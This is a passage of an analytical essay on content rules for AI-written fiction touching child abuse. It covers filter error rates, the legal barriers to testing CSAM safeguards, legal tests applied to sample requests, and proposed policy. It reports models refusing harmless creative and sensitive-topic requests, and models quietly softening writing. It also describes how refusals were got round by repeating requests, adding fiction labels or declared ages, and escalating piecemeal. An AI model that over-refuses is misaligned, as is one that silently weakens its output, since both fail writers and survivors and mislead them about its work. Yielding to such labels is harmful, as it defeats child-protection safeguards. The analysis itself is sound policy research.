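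Human review can correct some mistakes, but it is slow. Checking 109,800 refusals at one minute each would take one person 1,830 hours, or about a year of work. A second automatic check would be quicker. If it were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 91% of the remaining refusals would be correct, though the number of forbidden requests missed would rise from 100 to 199. In practice, both checks would probably make mistakes on the same scenes, so the improvement would be smaller.

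How much error is acceptable depends on what happens after the software flags something. A user who is wrongly refused loses a page of fiction and can try another tool, while a report to NCMEC can lead to a police investigation. OpenAI bans accounts over CSAM and reports both uploads and requests to NCMEC, but a person reviews the material after the software flags it. Without that review, a filter like the one in the first row would send the authorities roughly ten mistaken reports for every correct one.

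The right threshold for refusing a request also depends on how much harm a miss would do. One sexualised picture of a real child can circulate for years, so a developer may reasonably tolerate many wrongful refusals to prevent it. A missed scene of excessive gore merely shows something unpleasant to the person who asked for it. Using the same threshold for both would either endanger children or restrict horror writers for very little benefit.

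### Testing a rule when the result may be illegal

A developer can only find out how often a filter fails by testing it. For most rules, testers try to make the model break the rule and record what it produces. Testers who do this with CSAM risk committing a crime, because each successful attempt produces an illegal image.

OpenAI says that US law makes it illegal to test models with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. This slightly overstates the law, since *Free Speech Coalition* protects wholly virtual images that are not obscene. But a tester can't know whether the model will produce an obscene picture or one that resembles a real child. A company might argue that a picture made to test a safeguard has serious scientific value under *Miller*, but it would be doing so to defend its own employees, and few lawyers would advise them to rely on that argument.

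Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in US federal or state law. OpenAI has supported a bill in New York, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which would give some legal protection to companies that work responsibly to detect and prevent abuse. A state law could protect testers from prosecution by New York, but not from federal prosecution.

Britain has gone further by creating a defence for testing in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The government can authorise organisations to check whether a system can produce CSAM or intimate images of adults who have not consented. In November 2026, however, Mai and colleagues reported that the defence was not yet in operation. They concluded that neither Britain nor the United States offered researchers a lawful way to do this testing that was widely available in practice.

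Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children, and may assume that a safeguard that works on these will also work on CSAM. Mai and colleagues warn that this may be wrong because a model may represent the illegal material differently, and offenders may adapt models in ways that the substitutes do not reproduce. A safeguard could then get excellent test results but fail on CSAM.

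Researchers can sometimes examine a model without producing pictures. Mai and colleagues describe a method in which researchers feed random noise into an image generator and study its internal activity to see whether someone has adapted it to make CSAM. This could help a website screen the models people upload, but it does not measure how often a general-purpose model would wrongly grant a request, which a developer needs to know for a calculation like the one above.

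Written fiction is easier to test than images. Federal CSAM law does not cover text, and testers can stop a model as soon as it starts to comply, before it has written the scene. They can also check whether it wrongly refuses survivors' memoirs and crime novels, which involves no illegal material. For images, a company can safely test the part of the system that reads requests, but this does not show what the generator would do with a request that got through. The EU now expects providers to have adequate safeguards against CSAM, but an American company may be unable to test its own directly without risking prosecution at home.

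## What does each test say about the same hard requests?

A filter's error rate means little until people agree on which refusals are mistakes. Some mistakes are obvious, but others depend on the rule. The differences are easiest to see when all four rules face the same requests. In each of these six, someone asks a model for text:

1. A survivor wants help with a non-graphic account of childhood abuse.
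2. A novelist wants a coming-of-age story about first love between two teenagers, with no sexual detail.
3. A student wants a critical essay on *Lolita*, Nabokov's novel narrated by a man who abuses a young girl.
4. A user wants sexual content about a character whom the request presents as a child but declares to be an adult.
5. A user wants sexual content about a named real adult.
6. A novelist wants a brutal battlefield scene.

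Two of the tests need adjusting for prose. The nearest equivalent of the appearance test is to ask what an ordinary reader would picture. The provenance test has to cover real people whom a text identifies. The subject-matter rule here is a ban on sexual content about minors.

| Request | Appearance test | Provenance test | Obscenity test | Subject-matter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor's account | Write | Write, although a real child was abused | Write | Write |
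| First love | Write | Write | Write | Write, if "sexual" excludes ordinary romance |
| Essay on *Lolita* | Write | Write | Write | Write, but perhaps without long quotations |
| Declared adult | Refuse | Write, because no real child is involved | Uncertain | Refuse, unless the stated age decides |
| Named real adult | Write, because nobody pictures a child | Refuse | Uncertain | Write, because no minor is involved |
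| Battlefield | Write | Write, if the soldiers are invented | Write | Write |

None of the rules blocks the survivor, the student or the novelist writing about first love if a developer applies it sensibly. A developer who applies the provenance test carelessly might still refuse the survivor's account, because it is the only one of the six requests that concerns the abuse of a real child. Refusing it would go against the reason for the test. In *Ferber*, Justice White worried about a record that circulates against the child's wishes, but the survivor has chosen to tell the story, and the account contains no sexual depiction.

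The teenage love story is allowed only if the developer has defined "sexual" carefully, since teenagers can fall in love and kiss without any sexual description. A critic of *Lolita* has to explain what the narrator does and how his charm misleads readers, but this doesn't require a sexual scene. The model can make a mistake by reacting to the topic and ignoring how it is handled. Long quotations are harder, because a ban with no exception for merit also covers a sexual passage by Nabokov.

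Only the provenance test gives a clear reason to refuse sexual content about a named adult. A jury in an obscenity case would consider prurience, offensiveness and value, but not the named person's interests. Lawmakers have increasingly protected those interests when pictures are involved. Mai and colleagues explain that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to distribute intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, though not to make or keep them. England and Wales also punish making them.

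Those laws do not settle how to treat text, but an explicit story about a real colleague can humiliate that person even if every reader knows it is invented. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discussed allowing erotica for adults while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A developer could reasonably extend that line to text. Novelists would lose little, because they can change the name, and the model could still write non-sexual satire about a politician.

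None of the four rules gives a reason to refuse the battlefield scene, which is not sexual and harms no real person. A developer that wants less gore can set a separate default, but that default should still allow violence in a war novel.

### An adult in name only

An Australian court has dealt with a case about a character's declared age. Lauren Mastrosa, a Sydney author, published a novel in which a woman whose stated age is eighteen role-plays as a toddler with an older man. Moore (2025) reports in *A Sydney ‘dark romance’ author is charged* that Mastrosa called the outcry a "huge misunderstanding" and insisted that the book was fictional.

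Despite both points, magistrate Bree Chisholm found her guilty of three child abuse material charges in February 2026, according to 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026). AAP's *Ex charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction* quotes Chisholm's reasoning that the description left readers with a mental image of a man with a young child. This is essentially an appearance test for prose. The law firm blog Criminal Defence Lawyers' *What is the meaning of child abuse material* notes that Australian courts take a broad view of what counts as a depiction, regardless of whether the material is imaginary.

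Mastrosa received an 18-month community corrections order in April and immediately appealed against both the conviction and the sentence, according to 1News' *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* (2026). Her case is harder than the declared-adult request because the character in her story is an adult who pretends to be a child, and a reader who accepts that premise could say that no child appears in the book. It is debatable whether a criminal court should override a novel's premise. In the declared-adult request, however, only the declaration makes the character an adult.

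If a rule relies on that declaration, the model refuses a scene without it and writes the same scene with it. The declaration is easy to add, so people who wanted the forbidden scene would soon learn to include it, and the rule would restrict only those who hadn't heard about it. The provenance test doesn't help because there is no real child, and a jury might or might not find the scene obscene.

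The model therefore has to judge the whole portrayal, including how the character speaks and how other characters treat them. No single feature should be decisive. Plenty of adults are short, shy or still living with their parents, and refusing to write about them would rule out many ordinary love stories. But if almost everything in the portrayal suggests a child and only the stated age suggests an adult, the model should disregard the stated age.

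A user's statement that a character is a child deserves more trust than a statement that the character is an adult. Calling a character a child doesn't help a user get a sexual scene, so a user who does it is probably describing what they want. A model can reasonably refuse on that statement alone, even if it would not accept a stated age of eighteen as proof of adulthood.

### Scoring the rules

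The declared-adult request splits the subject-matter rule into two versions, which perform very differently against the five criteria for a stable and defensible line. These ratings are for written fiction:

| Rule | Model can apply it | Survives rewording | Like cases come out alike | Matches its reason | Bearable cost to fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance test | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
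| Provenance test | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Obscenity test | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Subject matter, stated age decides | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Subject matter, whole portrayal decides | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The provenance test has the best ratings, but a model following it would write the declared-adult scene. The criteria measure how well a rule achieves its own purpose, and this rule is meant to protect real people. A developer that wants to refuse sexual content about invented children needs another rule as well.

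The reason for the appearance test fits written fiction poorly because Congress designed the test for images that pass for photographs. If the test is applied to what a reader would picture, it becomes very close to a subject-matter rule that considers the whole portrayal. The obscenity test protects serious fiction best but is the hardest for a model to apply.

The reason for a subject-matter rule based on the whole portrayal is rated only "fair" because it is either an unproven risk or the developer's unwillingness to produce such material. A company can reasonably refuse on either ground, but neither is as strong as the injury to a child in a recording.

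### How often do models refuse legitimate fiction?

The best recent evidence from creative writing comes from *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), which tested current models as tools for designing interactive stories, with tasks including dialogue, puzzles, maps and whole games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts, which its safety system had classified as dangerous cyber content, and it kept refusing when the researchers tried again. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

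The benchmark has only a few dozen text prompts, so four refusals are a noticeable share. But the researchers were comparing creative ability, not measuring refusals, so the share is weak evidence of how often novelists run into this problem. None of the refusals had to do with sexual content. They show that a filter built for one danger can interfere with fiction about something else.

Koenitz and colleagues got around some refusals by repeating the request and others by stating that the content was fictitious. That statement was true, and the outcome was sensible. But a model that changes its answer because someone has called a request fiction is relying on a label, as it would be if it accepted a declared age. This does little harm for a game map, where the label only corrects a misunderstanding, but it would be a bad way to decide the declared-adult request.

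Refusal rates on broader tests vary widely with the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused no more than 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts meant to provoke refusals, the rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. A company could truthfully quote either result, but neither set consists of requests from novelists.

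Free-expression researchers have found that chatbots answer more contentious prompts than they used to. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports the 2024 results of a test by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, in which most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. In a similar exercise with 64 prompts per model, The Future of Free Speech (2025) found that seven of eight models answered at least 73%. The prompts were about contentious political and social issues, such as reproductive rights and the legacy of colonialism, so the results may be of little use for judging how chatbots handle fiction.

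For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, looked at requests for politically critical flyers and poems. On average, models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about places with restrictive ones. Satirical poets could therefore get less help in the places where satire is riskiest.

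Evidence about child abuse as a topic is thinner. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found some clearly mistaken refusals on sensitive topics, including child grooming. The researchers chose scenarios on which models disagreed, so their results don't show how often such refusals normally occur. But the results do support the worry that models sometimes refuse people who want to understand or prevent abuse.

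Counting refusals also misses cases where a model appears to help but weakens the writing, as when a novelist asks for a frightening chapter and gets a mild one. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of creative writing with AI, people who reviewed the models' answers largely agreed on when a model had pushed the writing towards a neutral tone. The models moralised more often on harmless topics than on sensitive ones, perhaps because they gave brief answers on controversial subjects.

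None of these studies measured how often models refuse requests for serious fiction about abuse, the figure needed in the dispute over a literary exception. Researchers could measure this by collecting realistic requests from novelists and survivors, having editors and child-protection specialists judge the requests independently, and comparing those judgments with the models' answers.

### Should literary merit count?

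Concern about broad restrictions on AI writing dates back to at least 2023, when PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, argued in *Speech in the Machine* that free expression must be central to AI policy. A blunter thread on OpenAI's forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No. Stop Sterilizing Art*, complains that ChatGPT ruled out explicit content even after the company's chief executive had promised erotica for adults. One thread is only an anecdote, but the complaint is fair if a company's public promises and its model's answers differ.

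The Future of Free Speech argues more carefully. Its researchers call safeguards "natural and necessary" and list the generation of CSAM among companies' legitimate concerns. They object to vague or disproportionate restrictions and warn that AI systems could become "algorithmic gatekeepers of public discourse". Their policy review focused on hate speech and disinformation, but the same standard works for fiction, because a novelist needs to know what "sexual content" means before starting a book about abuse.

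Child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation have concentrated on images. The argument about books came up more directly at Mastrosa's sentencing. According to AAP, the court heard that the novel normalised child abuse material and fuelled the market for child exploitation. The market argument is at least as weak for a novel as it was for the Simpsons cartoons in the earlier Australian case.

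A better argument against a literary exception is that anyone could claim it. OpenAI uses this reasoning in its rules on political persuasion. Its model should not tailor persuasion to a particular person, even when a user asks it to change their own mind, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending" to be the target. A user who wants forbidden sexual material can pretend to be a novelist just as easily.

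Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, since the model's answer works more like a policy than a single decision. The model should refuse if the risk is high enough, even if nearly all the senders are honest, and it can help if the possible harm is low, even if most of them are not. A request for an essay on *Lolita* should pass easily, because an insincere student gets only an essay. The declared-adult request fails even if some senders are serious writers, since all of them would receive the same sexual scene.

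This argument rules out an exception that depends on who the user claims to be, but the developer can still distinguish depicting abuse from eroticising it in its definition of sexual content. The survivor and the novelist then don't have to prove that their work has merit, and nobody gains anything by pretending to be an artist.

Some serious literature would still be refused, such as a passage that describes an abuser's desire in sexual terms so that readers feel complicit and then appalled. Most novelists can write that passage without a model, but one who depends on a model because of a disability may not be able to. If the developer allowed the passage for that novelist, it would have to allow it for everyone who sent the same request.

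### A narrow ban, judgment and an offer

Under one compromise, an AI would never write sexual content about minors, would judge other material by context, and would offer to write the story without the sexual content. OpenAI's 2025 rules and Anthropic's constitution both come fairly close to this. Child-protection groups would get a ban that holds even when a user claims an artistic purpose. Writers could still explore abuse, war, cruelty and, where the product allows it, adult sexuality.

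The compromise works well for five of the six requests. The declared-adult request falls under the ban, provided the model considers the whole portrayal. The survivor's account, the love story and the essay fall outside it, and the battlefield scene needs only ordinary judgment about context. The compromise is weak on sexual content about a named real adult, where context rarely helps because the model cannot check whether that person has agreed. A second firm rule for identifiable people would be safer than judgment.

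A narrowly written ban can also become broad in practice, because many services put a separate filter in front of the model that may block a request before the model can consider its context. On one difficult set of prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while the model declined another 6.2%. The filter was responsible for nearly three-quarters of the refusals. Rewriting the model's specification would not have prevented those refusals, so a developer that adopts the compromise has to adjust its filters as well.

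The offer has to be useful to the writer. In OpenAI's example of a pupil and a teacher, the model keeps the subject and proposes a story about the consequences. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, records an older model's stock reply that declined explicit content and offered to help with "other creative story ideas", which doesn't help someone who already has an idea. The study found that newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons.

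Writers also differ in what they want from a refusal. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) collected reactions from 22 creative writers to refusals of ordinary, harmless requests. Their preferences depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. The sample is small and the requests weren't meant to be controversial, but the result suggests that a single standard reply is a poor idea. A writer planning a novel may welcome a different angle on a scene, but one who is polishing the last draft probably just wants to know what the model won't do.

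The model should also be open about what it leaves out. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it is the best it can do, although Claude may keep its reasons to itself. If a model removes the difficult part of a chapter without saying so, the novelist may conclude that the scene doesn't work, when in fact part of it is missing. A sentence about the omission lets the writer decide whether to accept the milder version or write the rest alone.

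A user who accepts the milder story the model offered may then ask for the missing detail a little at a time, and each request may look harmless by itself. The model therefore has to judge each new passage together with the ones before it. Honest novelists also revise in small steps, so the model should keep helping as long as the ban doesn't cover the scene as a whole.
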